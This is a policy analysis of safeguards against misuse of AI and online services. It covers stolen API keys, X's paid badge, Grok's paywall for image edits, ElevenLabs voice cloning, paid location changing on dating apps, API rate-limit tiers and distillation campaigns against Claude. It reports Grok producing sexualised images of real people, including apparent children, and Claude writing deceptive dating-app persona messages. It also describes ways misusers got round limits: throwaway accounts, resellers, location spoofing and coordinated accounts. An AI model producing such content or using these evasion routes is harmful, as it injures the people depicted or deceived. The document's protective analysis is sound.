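Many API keys work until someone cancels them, so a key in a forgotten file may still work years later. Okta and Unit 42 both recommend credentials that expire quickly, which would leave a reseller little time to use stolen ones. Both companies sell products for managing credentials, but the advice makes sense regardless. The customer must set up software to keep requesting new credentials, which is a modest job for a large company but an obstacle for a student with a weekend project. Short-lived credentials also do little against an intruder who has enough control of the company's account to issue new ones.

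A newer method ties each session token to one device, so a copy will not work elsewhere. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support it, but websites must add support too. Few customers would notice any inconvenience from the change.

Spending caps limit the loss even when nobody detects the theft. KPMG describes a three-person team in Mexico whose usual bill was $180 a month. A thief used the team's Google Cloud key to run up more than $82,000 in 48 hours. At that average rate, a $1,000 cap would have stopped the thief after about 35 minutes while still allowing the team more than five times its normal spending.

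However, a cap limits real customers as well as thieves, so an app that becomes popular overnight could go offline. The software developer Willison (2026) would accept that risk, and argues that AI companies need to offer stricter caps. Unit 42 warns that an intruder who controls a company's account may be able to remove its limits. Requiring a second person to approve any increase would make this harder, but it would also cause some delay when the company needs more.

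Alerts interrupt honest customers less than caps do, but they help only if someone responds. At $100,000 a day, a theft that begins at midnight will cost more than $33,000 by eight in the morning. Alerts for unusual spending also go off when a company launches a product or starts using agents, and people who receive many false alarms tend to ignore them. An alert for an account's first use of any AI service should cause fewer false alarms. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident.

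Checks on free credit can be stricter when more money is at stake. A provider can reasonably ask for company records and a video call before it gives a startup $100,000, though a genuine founder may have to wait a week or two. It cannot afford those checks for a $100 credit. It could instead release the small credit in instalments, so that farmers get less from each account before the provider detects it. Honest newcomers would then have less to experiment with in their first few days.

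Okta recommends that new customers sign up with a passkey, a login credential that replaces a password. It considers passkeys too costly for bots to create in bulk and has not seen them in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks, though fraudsters have had little reason to try them while so many services accept an email address and a password. Even a small extra cost per account could matter, since resellers seem to get no more than $15 for $100 of credit.

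Providers can also give honest buyers a better alternative to resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest academic prices, sponsored research access and collaborations in which co-authors in supported countries run the queries. These options would take some revenue and staff time from providers, and export rules limit what they can offer. But as more researchers get official access, misusers have fewer honest customers to hide among at resellers.

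## Paywalls and paid badges presented as safeguards

Some providers have responded to abuse by charging for the feature involved, and others have promoted a paid feature as a cure for abuse. Examples include the blue check mark on X, image generation by X's chatbot Grok, and voice cloning by the speech company ElevenLabs. All three cost between $5 and $8 a month, and each provider later added safeguards unrelated to payment.

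### X's blue check mark

Until November 2022, Twitter gave its badge to accounts it considered active, notable and authentic, and applicants might have to send a photograph of a driver's licence. Elon Musk, who had bought the company in October, replaced this system with a subscription and argued that charging for the badge would help against bots. Anyone can open free accounts in bulk, but 10,000 subscriptions at $8 each cost $80,000 a month. Twitter promised subscribers a higher ranking in search, mentions and replies, which it said would make scams, spam and bots less visible.

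Twitter kept its free accounts, so a bot operator could do without the badge. Charging for the badge therefore hurts bots only if readers or the ranking system give less attention to accounts that have not paid. But the more a badge affects who gets attention, the more it is worth to someone who wants to deceive people.

The new badge went on sale on 9 November 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) lists some of the people and companies that impostors then imitated, including Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly. The false Eli Lilly account tweeted that insulin was now free. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter took about eight hours to remove the tweet, by which time Eli Lilly's market value had dropped by billions of dollars, though it does not claim that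 the tweet caused the fall. It also describes the tweet as partly a satire on the price of insulin, so the $8 price of a badge evidently did not deter even impostors who expected no profit.

Twitter stopped selling the badge after two days. When sales resumed on 12 December, a subscriber needed an account at least 90 days old, a confirmed phone number and no recent changes to the profile. These conditions dealt with impersonation more directly than the fee did, because an impostor could no longer open an account, name it after a drug company and get a badge the same day. Impostors could not pay to skip the wait, except by buying an older account. Twitter later cut the minimum age to 30 days.

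X told the Commission that staff also look at every application to some extent. From the number of applications and reviewers, the Commission estimated that reviewers spent an average of at most 53 to 79 seconds on each account, though they may take longer over suspicious ones. In about a minute, a reviewer could probably spot an account impersonating someone as famous as LeBron James but could not establish whether an unknown financial adviser exists.

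### What readers thought the badge meant

Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 American adults in January 2023, soon after the relaunch. When asked in an open question what a verified badge meant, 61% wrote that the account's owner was who they claimed to be. They were then asked what Twitter required for a blue check, and 52% said Twitter confirmed the owner's identity, which it no longer did, while 57% said the owner had to pay. At least 25 people must have given both answers, so some people who knew the badge was for sale still thought Twitter checked buyers' identities.

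With a sample of this size, the 52% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the true share could be a little under half. Twitter had also not yet removed the badges granted under its old rules, so a reader who trusted a blue check in January 2023 would sometimes have been right. On the other hand, Xiao and colleagues recruited participants through an online survey platform, who are probably more comfortable with technology than the general public.

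Twitter had introduced gold checks for companies and grey ones for governments to reduce the confusion. In the survey, 80% of people did not know what a gold check meant and 87% did not know what a grey one meant.

A badge can mislead people about who runs an account even if it does not make them believe what the account says. Xiao and colleagues cite two studies from 2019 in which Twitter's badge did not make tweets seem more credible, and only 7% of the people they surveyed linked verification to credibility or accuracy. Mistaken identity is therefore the more serious concern. Someone sceptical of celebrities' opinions may still give their booking details to an account that appears to belong to a travel company.

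Xiao and colleagues also examined who bought the badge. They took 15 million English-language tweets from October 2022 and checked which of the 2.85 million accounts behind them had a badge just before the change and which had one about two months later. Accounts that promoted cryptocurrency, posted conservative political content or praised Musk were disproportionately likely to gain a badge. Xiao and colleagues think the cryptocurrency result suggests deliberate exploitation of the public's misunderstanding. That may be right, but promoting cryptocurrency is not in itself fraud, and honest enthusiasts also want attention.

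### The European decision on the badge

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the EU's Digital Services Act. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* puts the share for X's paid badge at €45 million. The rest concerned X's archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers who asked for data. The act forbids platforms to claim falsely that they have verified their users, though it does not require them to verify users, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

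X kept the old badge and the words "verified account" after it dropped the identity check behind them. Users had to click three times from their timeline to reach an explanation of the new meaning. The Commission contrasted this with Meta, which also sells a badge on Facebook and Instagram but requires a government photo ID. The Commission thus objected to what X implied about paying customers rather than to charging for a badge.

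The Commission also found that X knew about the problem. In its 2023 risk assessment, X acknowledged that some users might wrongly think it had verified a subscriber's identity. Before the launch, Twitter employees had written a long warning about impersonation and confusion. X replied that the warning concerned an early version and that the December relaunch had better protections. This reply is reasonable on impersonation, but the later protections did little to make clear to readers that the badge's meaning had changed.

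X argued that the law was unclear, that users generally understood the change and that the old system had made mistakes too. It also questioned the value of the survey evidence. The survey's size and date give that objection some force. The Commission also quoted a remark by Xiao and colleagues that older people and those with lower digital literacy may be modestly more likely to misunderstand the badge, but the correlations behind it were tiny and not statistically significant. X has access to millions of users and could have produced better evidence, but it told the Commission that it had done no research on how people interpret the badge.

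The decision includes a rare expert assessment of Musk's argument about bots. A former Twitter employee with experience of disrupting sophisticated attackers told the Commission that an $8 charge could deter some financially motivated spam but would be trivial for "cost-insensitive actors", such as governments trying to influence elections. A government that ran 1,000 paid accounts would spend $8,000 a month, less than the monthly salary of many of the people it would need to run them.

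The subscription also buys reach. The consumer organisation BEUC observed in July 2026 that X's algorithm seems to boost paid accounts systematically, whatever they post, and that a fraudster can subscribe from $3 a month. X lists the check mark as a feature of its Premium and Premium+ tiers, but not of the cheaper Basic tier. Basic still moves a subscriber's replies up the page, so a fraudster can buy some extra visibility without qualifying for a badge. France's campaign finance authority treated the boost as a form of advertising and barred candidates from using it in the six months before an election.

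Two X companies, their parent X.AI Holdings and Musk filed appeals with the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X also proposed changes to the badge in March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). X now calls subscribers in the European Economic Area "Premium" instead of "verified", and tells them on its help page that "It's business as usual."

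The new label removes the false word but leaves the badge. Readers scrolling through replies see only the badge, so the change makes little difference to them unless they open the account's page. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published in July, covers the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not the badge. A board of national regulators had advised that X's plan was insufficient even on those points, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit.

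### Grok's image paywall

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted. A user could reply to a photograph with a request, and Grok would publish the altered image underneath, where anyone, including the person pictured, could see it.

Three analyses estimated how many sexualised images Grok posted. The researcher Genevieve Oh examined the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or edited to remove clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From that sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that at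 least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. The Center's total included men and children as well as women, and it counted people in swimwear or underwear. The Center did not examine the requests, so it could not tell how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. Sampling error hardly affects the 3 million figure, but it matters more for the estimate about children, which rests on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 over a period of less than two weeks.

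On 9 January 2026, people who asked Grok for images in replies began getting a message that the feature was limited to paying subscribers. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* put the price at $8 a month and called the paywall "pretty leaky". Non-subscribers could still edit images with a separate button on X or through Grok's app and website. Subscribers could continue to post altered images publicly on X.

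X defended limiting image generation to subscribers by saying it would help ensure that people who broke the law or its rules could be held responsible. Payment gives X a card record for the account, but that record matters mainly if the police or a victim's lawyer asks for it. The requests were already public, and X could ban the accounts that made them without knowing who owned them.

Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, called the change "the monetisation of abuse". Its head of technology-facilitated abuse, Emma Pickering, conceded that charging "may marginally reduce volume and improve traceability", but added that better tracing offers little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction. A fee may deter people who were just following a craze, while the provider earns money from those who continue. X also lists higher Grok usage limits as a benefit of Premium,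 so a subscription meant to make abusers accountable could let them make more images.

The paywall was X's main response for only five days. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The block removed this harmful function for everyone, including paying subscribers, so it did not depend on deciding which customers to trust. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, called the block a "welcome development" but continued the investigation it had opened two days earlier, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

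It also did not end the problem. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform. This is stronger evidence of poor removal than of a failure to block new images, though the distinction may not matter much to the women who appear in them.

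Regulators had reached few conclusions by autumn. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI, Grok's developer, was outside its jurisdiction in this case. That left Ofcom to investigate X, although Grok's separate app and website had been among the ways around X's paywall. Ofcom also planned an audit in February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices.

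In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some age-restricted pornography on X was visible to users who had not proved they were adults, and X had fixed the fault. But Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and it had not issued provisional findings on the illegal images. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European Commission opened its own investigation into Grok's images early in the year, and BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) listed it in July among the Commission's unresolved matters with X.

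### Voice cloning and the Biden robocall

ElevenLabs sells software that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. It opened a public test version in January 2023, and within days users of the message board 4chan were using it to fake recordings of celebrities reading racist and violent texts. ElevenLabs said almost all the malicious recordings came from free, anonymous accounts and that it needed more identity verification, so it limited voice cloning to paying customers. Its cheapest paid plan cost $5 a month.

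The company's observation is weaker evidence for a paywall than it sounds. In the first week of a free test, most users of any kind probably had free accounts, and misusers had no reason to pay for what they could get free. ElevenLabs needed to know how many misusers would subscribe once they had to, and it could not learn that from the behaviour of free accounts.

On 21 January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them not to vote in the state's primary two days later. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, concluded that the caller had almost certainly used ElevenLabs's software. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible.

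An industry group that traces illegal robocalls followed the calls back from the recipients' phone companies to Lingo Telecom, which had carried them, and to Life Corporation, a Texas company that had placed them. In February, a New Orleans magician told NBC News that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording, which he said took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Kramer then admitted he was behind the call and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

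According to public accounts, Kramer was identified through phone records and the magician's own statement, not ElevenLabs's billing records. Even perfect billing records would have led first to the magician, who made the recording that Kramer commissioned. Payment records can identify a subscriber, but they may not reveal whom the subscriber is working for.

The penalties also came mostly from telephone law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, fined Kramer $6 million because the calls falsely displayed the number of a former chair of New Hampshire's Democratic Party. Kramer has said he will not pay. Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million for failing to check that the caller was entitled to use the number. The FCC also ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices cover voices made with AI. New Hampshire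 charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

ElevenLabs has since added safeguards that check the voice as well as the customer. It blocks attempts to clone certain politicians' voices, and it offers a tool that estimates whether a recording came from its software. For its most realistic clones, it asks the customer to read a short text aloud and compares that reading with the recordings they supplied. This makes it much harder to clone a voice without the speaker's consent.

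The quicker and cheaper kind of cloning had a weaker check. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning companies in March 2025 and found that four of them, including ElevenLabs, had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. ElevenLabs charged the researchers $5 and asked them to confirm, by ticking a box, that they had the right to use the voice. A list of blocked politicians would have hindered Kramer, but it does not stop a fraudster from copying a grandson's voice from a video to deceive his grandmother.

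### Volume, tracing and people willing to pay

Grok's paywall had the best chance of reducing the volume of misuse. Many who made sexualised images were probably following a trend, and even a small fee and the trouble of entering card details would have put some of them off. But the published estimates cover the days before the paywall, and X blocked the edits five days after it began charging. Any fall after mid-January could have come from either measure or from fading interest. X could separate these causes better than anyone by publishing daily counts for 9 to 14 January, split by how users reached the feature.

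The effect on bots at X is just as hard to establish, because a count of paid bots would miss operators who stayed with free accounts. ElevenLabs could compare the share of paying accounts it bans with the share of free accounts it banned in January 2023, but it would have to allow for misusers who moved to another company, since four of the six companies in the Consumer Reports test let the researchers clone a voice for free.

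Payment seems more useful for tracing offenders, at least when they are the customer and use their own card, but tracing helps only after the harm has occurred. The fake Eli Lilly account stayed up for about eight hours even though it belonged to a paying subscriber, and a victim of an altered photograph needs the image removed long before a court can order X to name the person who requested the alteration.

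The misusers who gain most from the abuse will still pay. A fee that removes half of all spam does a lot of good, because the damage grows with the number of messages. Fees help far less where one act can cause serious harm. A former partner who wants to humiliate a particular woman needs only one image, and $8 is a small part of what some people will spend on harassment. Kramer paid the magician 30 times the price of ElevenLabs's cheapest plan, so doubling that price would have made little difference to him.

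## Paid location changing on dating apps

Dating apps mostly introduce people who are near each other, but some let users pay to change their location. This helps scammers reach richer victims, and it can also let a stranger look through the profiles of people at a particular place.

### Who sees whom

*Swipe Left for Identity Theft* (Dhondt, Le Pochat et al., 2024) examined 15 popular dating apps as they were in January 2023. A typical app reads the phone's position from satellite signals and looks for other users within a distance the user has chosen. Tinder shows these people one at a time, and two users can message each other only after both have liked each other. Grindr, an app for LGBTQ people, shows nearby users in a grid, and a user can usually message any of them straight away. Many apps also display how far away each person is. Tinder makes this distance approximate by treating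 everyone in the same one-mile square as if they were at its centre.

Tinder's Passport Mode lets a subscriber see and be seen by people in a chosen city. According to a commercial guide, Photofeeler's *How to Change Your Location on Tinder (The ONLY Reliable Way)*, people in the subscriber's home area stop seeing the profile.

According to Photofeeler, Tinder used to show people in the new city an aeroplane icon with the words "Swiping in" and the city's name, but later replaced this with a plain distance, such as 1,000 km. SwipeStats' *Tinder Passport*, another commercial guide, says the distance line now disappears for Passport users, and that experienced users recognise the gap as a sign of Passport use. Neither guide is official, and Tinder's help page for the feature does not mention a label. If SwipeStats is right, only people who already know the app well will notice the warning,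 and they are probably not the easiest to deceive.

Grindr has two features for changing location. Explore lets a user browse profiles in another place, while Roam puts the user's own profile there for an hour. Grindr's *Roam For the Holidays* (2024) gives the usual price of Roam as $5.99 an hour. According to Grindr's *Roam*, other people see a blue pin on the profile with either the word "Roaming" or the time the user expects to arrive.

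### Honest and dishonest uses

Travellers are the obvious customers. Grindr explained in *Bringing the Global Gayborhood to Your Pocket, Starting with Travel* that users had asked for a way to tell people about a visit before they arrived. Someone thinking of moving to another city can also get an idea of the dating scene there first. In a country where being gay is dangerous, a person can place their profile abroad and talk to people there. If Photofeeler is right that the profile then disappears at home, neighbours and the local police are also less likely to come across it.

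A romance scammer pretends to fall in love with a victim to get money. Seeming local can make the scammer more believable, but many of the usual stories do not require it. Incognia (2022) repeats some common excuses for never meeting, such as working on an oil rig, serving in the military or being a doctor with an international organisation. A scammer who uses one of these excuses has already admitted to being far away, but still needs people in prosperous cities to see the profile. Changing location therefore probably helps these scammers more by extending their reach than by making them seem nearby.

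Other misusers target a particular person or place. Stalkers usually know their victims, as Dhondt and colleagues point out, and often know roughly where they live. A stalker who gives an app a false position near the victim can find the victim's profile from anywhere. Using free accounts, Dhondt and colleagues could work out a user's precise or nearly precise location on six of the 15 apps. They told all the companies, and nine indicated that they had fixed problems the study found.

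Remote browsing is also risky in places where being on the app is itself sensitive. A stranger who browses Grindr profiles at a military base or a religious college may learn who there is gay without contacting anyone.

### What romance scams cost

Romance scams cause large losses, but official figures don't measure how much location changing contributes to them. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, reports that losses rose by 22% in 2025 and gives the total as $1.48 million. This is evidently a misprint for $1.48 billion, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives the agency's total for the first nine months alone as $1.16 billion.

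The FTC also puts the loss at $2,020 per person, which must be a median rather than an average. In the third quarter of 2025, about 11,200 people reported losing $398 million. The median loss was $2,218, but a minority of victims lost far more, which raised the average to about $35,500.

The FBI recorded $929 million in losses to romance and similar confidence scams in 2025. Adding the FTC's total to this could count some losses twice, because a victim can report to both agencies. In Britain, City of London Police reported £102 million in romance fraud losses for the same year and a sharp rise in cases (*Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply*). Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre counted A$28.6 million in losses among 1,330 people, an average of about A$21,500 each.

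Actual losses are probably much higher. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

None of these agencies reports what share of the losses involved a paid location changer, and no other public source appears to. The FTC's figures do not isolate dating apps. Nearly 60% of people who lost money to a romance scam in 2025 and named a means of contact said the scam began on social media. The FTC counts "website or app" as a separate category, and if that category includes dating apps, at most about 40% of these victims met the scammer on one. Tinder could produce better evidence by comparing rates of Passport use between accounts it bans for fraud and other accounts.

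### Faking the phone's location for free

Location spoofing means making a phone report a false position. Android and iOS allow this so that programmers can test their apps, and free spoofing apps let people with no technical skill do it.

In July 2022, Incognia tested 24 dating apps on Android using an app that fakes the phone's location. Nineteen of the dating apps asked for the phone's location. Seven of those accepted the false location, eight did not, and Incognia recorded no result for the other four. Incognia's headline figure of 37% counts those four as rejecting it. Among the 15 apps with a clear result, nearly half accepted it.

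Incognia sells software that detects spoofing, so it benefits if dating companies think they have a spoofing problem. It did publish its procedure, and it used only the simplest method, so a more skilled person could probably have fooled more of the apps. But the test is more than four years old and covered few apps, any of which may have improved since. The seven apps that failed were all from North America or the Asia-Pacific region, and none of the five from Europe, the Middle East and Africa failed.

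Some users may not need to spoof their phone's location. Dhondt and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 apps they studied let users enter a town instead of sharing that location. This gives honest users some privacy, since the app never learns their exact position. But a person who lies about the town gets much of what Passport provides without paying.

The paid feature is still more convenient than spoofing. It needs no extra software, and subscribers can switch cities without giving every other app on the phone a false location. For a provider, its main advantage is that subscribers disclose that they are not in the location shown. Tinder can label a Passport profile, limit its movements or keep it out of certain places, but it can't do this to a spoofed profile until it detects the spoofing. A dating app that stopped selling location changes would lose this information about the users who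 now disclose them.

Incognia suggests that apps with a travel mode should check the phone's real location in the background while still letting the user search elsewhere. An app could then detect that an account claiming to be in Boston has never connected from North America. The check would be of little use if it were easy to spoof, and users would have to share more data with a company that already has a lot of information about them.

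### Grindr in the Olympic village

The Olympic Games gather thousands of athletes in a small area, including some who have not come out or whose home countries punish homosexuality. During the Tokyo Games in 2021, people elsewhere used Grindr's Explore feature to view profiles in the athletes' village and posted some of what they found on social media. The magazine Scene reports that outsiders also used location data to pinpoint athletes at earlier Games.

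Balance (2026), Grindr's chief product officer, writes in *Grindr Disables Location Features in Olympic Village for Milano Cortina 2026* that the company responded by restricting location features, first at the Beijing Winter Games in 2022, then in Paris in 2024 and at Milano Cortina in 2026. In 2026, Grindr turned off Explore and Roam within the village so that nobody outside could browse or message users inside. It also stopped showing distances by default, though athletes could choose to share an approximate distance. In Paris, the block on remote browsing also covered athletic facilities, according to Fortune (2024).

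PinkNews' *Grindr announces extra safety measures for LGBTQ+ athletes at Winter Olympics* (2026) counted at least 41 openly LGBTQ athletes at the 2026 Games. The restrictions matter most to LGBTQ athletes who are not out, because someone who sees them on the app could out them.

Turning off Explore removes the easiest way for outsiders to browse the village, and no subscription restores it. But someone who makes their phone report a position inside the village might still look like a resident, and Balance describes no defence against that. Hiding distances has limits too. In their 2023 tests, Dhondt and colleagues could place a Grindr user within a square about 111 metres wide even if the user had hidden their distance, including in countries such as Egypt, where Grindr hides distances for everyone. Grindr may have fixed this before the later Games. Blurring positions before the app calculates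 any distance, as Tinder does with its one-mile squares, is more dependable.

Grindr also gave everyone in the village some privacy tools that it normally sells, such as disappearing messages and screenshot blocking. It usually charges for protection as well as for reach, and so do other apps. Three that Dhondt and colleagues examined let only paying users hide parts of their profiles. A student in a hostile country may need these tools as much as an Olympic skier does but be less able to afford them.

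### Safeguards that do not depend on price

A visible label is the most direct way to stop users from falsely appearing to be nearby. It hardly inconveniences honest travellers, since someone arriving in Madrid on Friday usually wants people to know that. On Grindr, however, users supply the arrival time themselves, so a scammer can promise to arrive in three weeks and then invent a cancelled flight. A label also doesn't protect people from being watched, because the harm comes from what the watcher sees.

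Providers can also limit how often a profile changes location or how long it stays there. A Roam session lasts an hour and cannot be paused, whereas Tinder lets subscribers move as often as they like. Tinder Plus cost $24.99 a month in late 2025, which would buy about four hours of Roam at its usual price. A cap of a few cities a month would inconvenience few travellers but hinder someone searching many places for one person. It would hardly affect a romance scammer, who needs only one well-chosen city and can spend weeks on one victim.

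Grindr also limits messages, but the limit depends on the user's plan. While browsing a Roam destination, a free user can send one message, an Xtra subscriber can send five, and an Unlimited subscriber can send as many as they like. This slows down casual nuisances but exempts anyone willing to buy the top plan. A limit that applied to every new account would be a better safeguard against fraud.

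Face checks address a different part of the deception. Tinder's *Face Check scan* describes a video selfie that the company compares with the user's profile photos and with the faces on other accounts. Tinder may require Passport users to take the scan before they can connect with people in a region where residents must take it. Hinge's *Mandatory Liveness, Photo Verification, and Duplicate Account Detection* describes a similar rule for users who move their profile into such a region. Without these rules, a scammer could avoid the check by signing up somewhere that did not require it.

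The face scan makes it harder to use a stranger's photographs or run many accounts with one face. It does not show where the person is, and a scammer willing to use their own face can pass. Honest users also have to hand over biometric data, which Tinder normally keeps while the account exists. A document check could add a name and a country, but it would intrude more on privacy, and scammers can defeat it with forged or borrowed documents.

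Location-based rules can protect people regardless of what other users have paid for. Grindr excludes some regions from its Roam feature because of the danger to LGBTQ people there. Tinder went further in July 2019 by introducing an alert for LGBTQ users who open the app in any of nearly 70 countries that penalised same-sex relationships. Tinder hid these users' profiles unless they chose to be visible, and even then it didn't show their sexual orientation or gender identity until they left the country.

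Hiding an at-risk user's profile protects them from a Passport subscriber, a spoofer or a police officer across the street, because none of the three can see it. Removing sensitive details from a visible profile protects them less. In 2023, Dhondt and colleagues found that Tinder's servers sent non-binary users' gender identities to other users' phones even when the app did not display them, so a technically skilled stranger could have read them.

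The 2019 alert protected only users who had told Tinder that they were LGBTQ, and it depended on an up-to-date list of dangerous countries. Users who stayed hidden also could not meet anyone through the app. Tinder let users choose whether to be visible but hid them by default, which is sensible because being visible in the wrong place could lead to arrest, a far worse outcome than a missed date.

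## Higher rate limits and bulk use

Some kinds of misuse are worthwhile only when repeated thousands or millions of times, whereas a romance scammer can make a living from a few victims. Rate limits are an AI provider's most direct control over high-volume misuse, and higher limits are one of the main things developers get for spending more.

### How rate limits work

Providers usually count requests and tokens separately and stop an account at whichever limit it reaches first. An account allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute must pause after 20 short questions, even if they add up to only 2,000 tokens. Anthropic refills each allowance continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one request a second.

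Per-minute limits mainly protect the provider's capacity. OpenAI also restrains sudden growth with a rule of thumb that an account already sending a million input tokens a minute should increase its traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

Spending limits protect the customer's budget. Google stops some accounts on its lowest paid tier when they spend $10 within ten minutes. A thief with a stolen key would therefore need about four hours to reach the tier's $250 monthly cap, which gives the owner some chance to notice the theft.

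Both kinds of limit also help with safety, because they slow down misuse while the provider looks for signs of abuse. But a rate limit doesn't depend on what the requests contain, so it applies equally to 10,000 phishing emails and 10,000 product descriptions.

### How developers move up

The three providers publish quite different criteria for their usage tiers.

| Provider and tier | Published requirement | Monthly spending limit |
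|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 in total purchases | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 in total purchases | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 in total purchases | $200,000 |
| Google Tier 1 | Active billing account | $250 |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days since first payment | $2,000 |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 |
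| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 |

OpenAI assigns usage tiers by payment alone, and its published criteria no longer include a waiting period. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces older rules under which the top tier required $1,000 in payments and at least 30 days since the first one, and had a monthly limit of $10,000. A developer can now get 20 times that limit for half the money. OpenAI controls access to its models separately, so reaching a tier does not unlock every model.

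Google bases its tiers on both spending and time. It counts spending on all its cloud services, so a company that has rented Google's servers for years can qualify for a high tier before it sends its first prompt. In rare cases Google may refuse an upgrade after a review. Google has also loosened its criteria. In 2025, it required more than $250 and 30 days for Tier 2. According to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Google lowered the spending thresholds to help users with a strong payment history. However, the wait is now three days, which is a short payment history, and many people whose card details have been stolen will not have seen a statement by then.

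Anthropic has moved away from spending thresholds. In 2025, buying $40 of credit took a customer to the second tier. Now no deposit or purchase moves a customer up, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*. Under a partial exception on the same page, an organisation that links a Team subscription to claim its monthly API credit goes to at least the Build tier. Money also matters indirectly, because customers pay for most of the usage history that counts towards a higher tier. Anthropic does not publish how much history each tier requires, which makes the system harder for misusers to game but also makes it harder for an honest company to plan a product launch.

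### What misusers do with volume

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 personas to at least 25,000 people. The apps rationed messages and sold refills. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

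If each message took one request, the studio averaged about 117 requests a minute. Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows at least 1,000 a minute on each model, so a rate limit at that level would not have hindered the studio even if it had used only one account. The tier's $500 spending cap would have been more of an obstacle, because two weeks of messages at a tenth of a cent each would cost more than $2,300. The studio got around such limits by using resellers and many throwaway accounts.

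Volume also helps people who test a provider's safeguards, because a filter that fails once in 10,000 attempts will probably fail at least once for someone who can make 50,000.

The largest documented campaigns aimed to copy a model through distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training a weaker model to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company covertly copies another company's model on an industrial scale without permission.

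Distillation saves the copier much of the time and computing power that the original developer spent. In Anthropic's experiments, it produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic also found that distillation could help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. In an April 2026 memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios argued that copied abilities may not hold up as providers get better at detecting and blocking distillation.

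### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Share | Abilities it sought, according to Anthropic |
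|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Almost 80% | Programming, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 20% | Agents, programming, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but generated very little of the traffic. Its accounts were identifiable because they sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, and some shared payment methods. Anthropic says it used data attached to the requests to trace them to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

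Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic linked the accounts to Moonshot by matching request data to the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and found that its timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary customer would usually want to test a new model before moving so much work to it, although a company that always uses the latest version might also switch quickly.

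Individual prompts could look harmless. Anthropic gives an example that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which thousands of real analysts might want. The request became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts together sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability.

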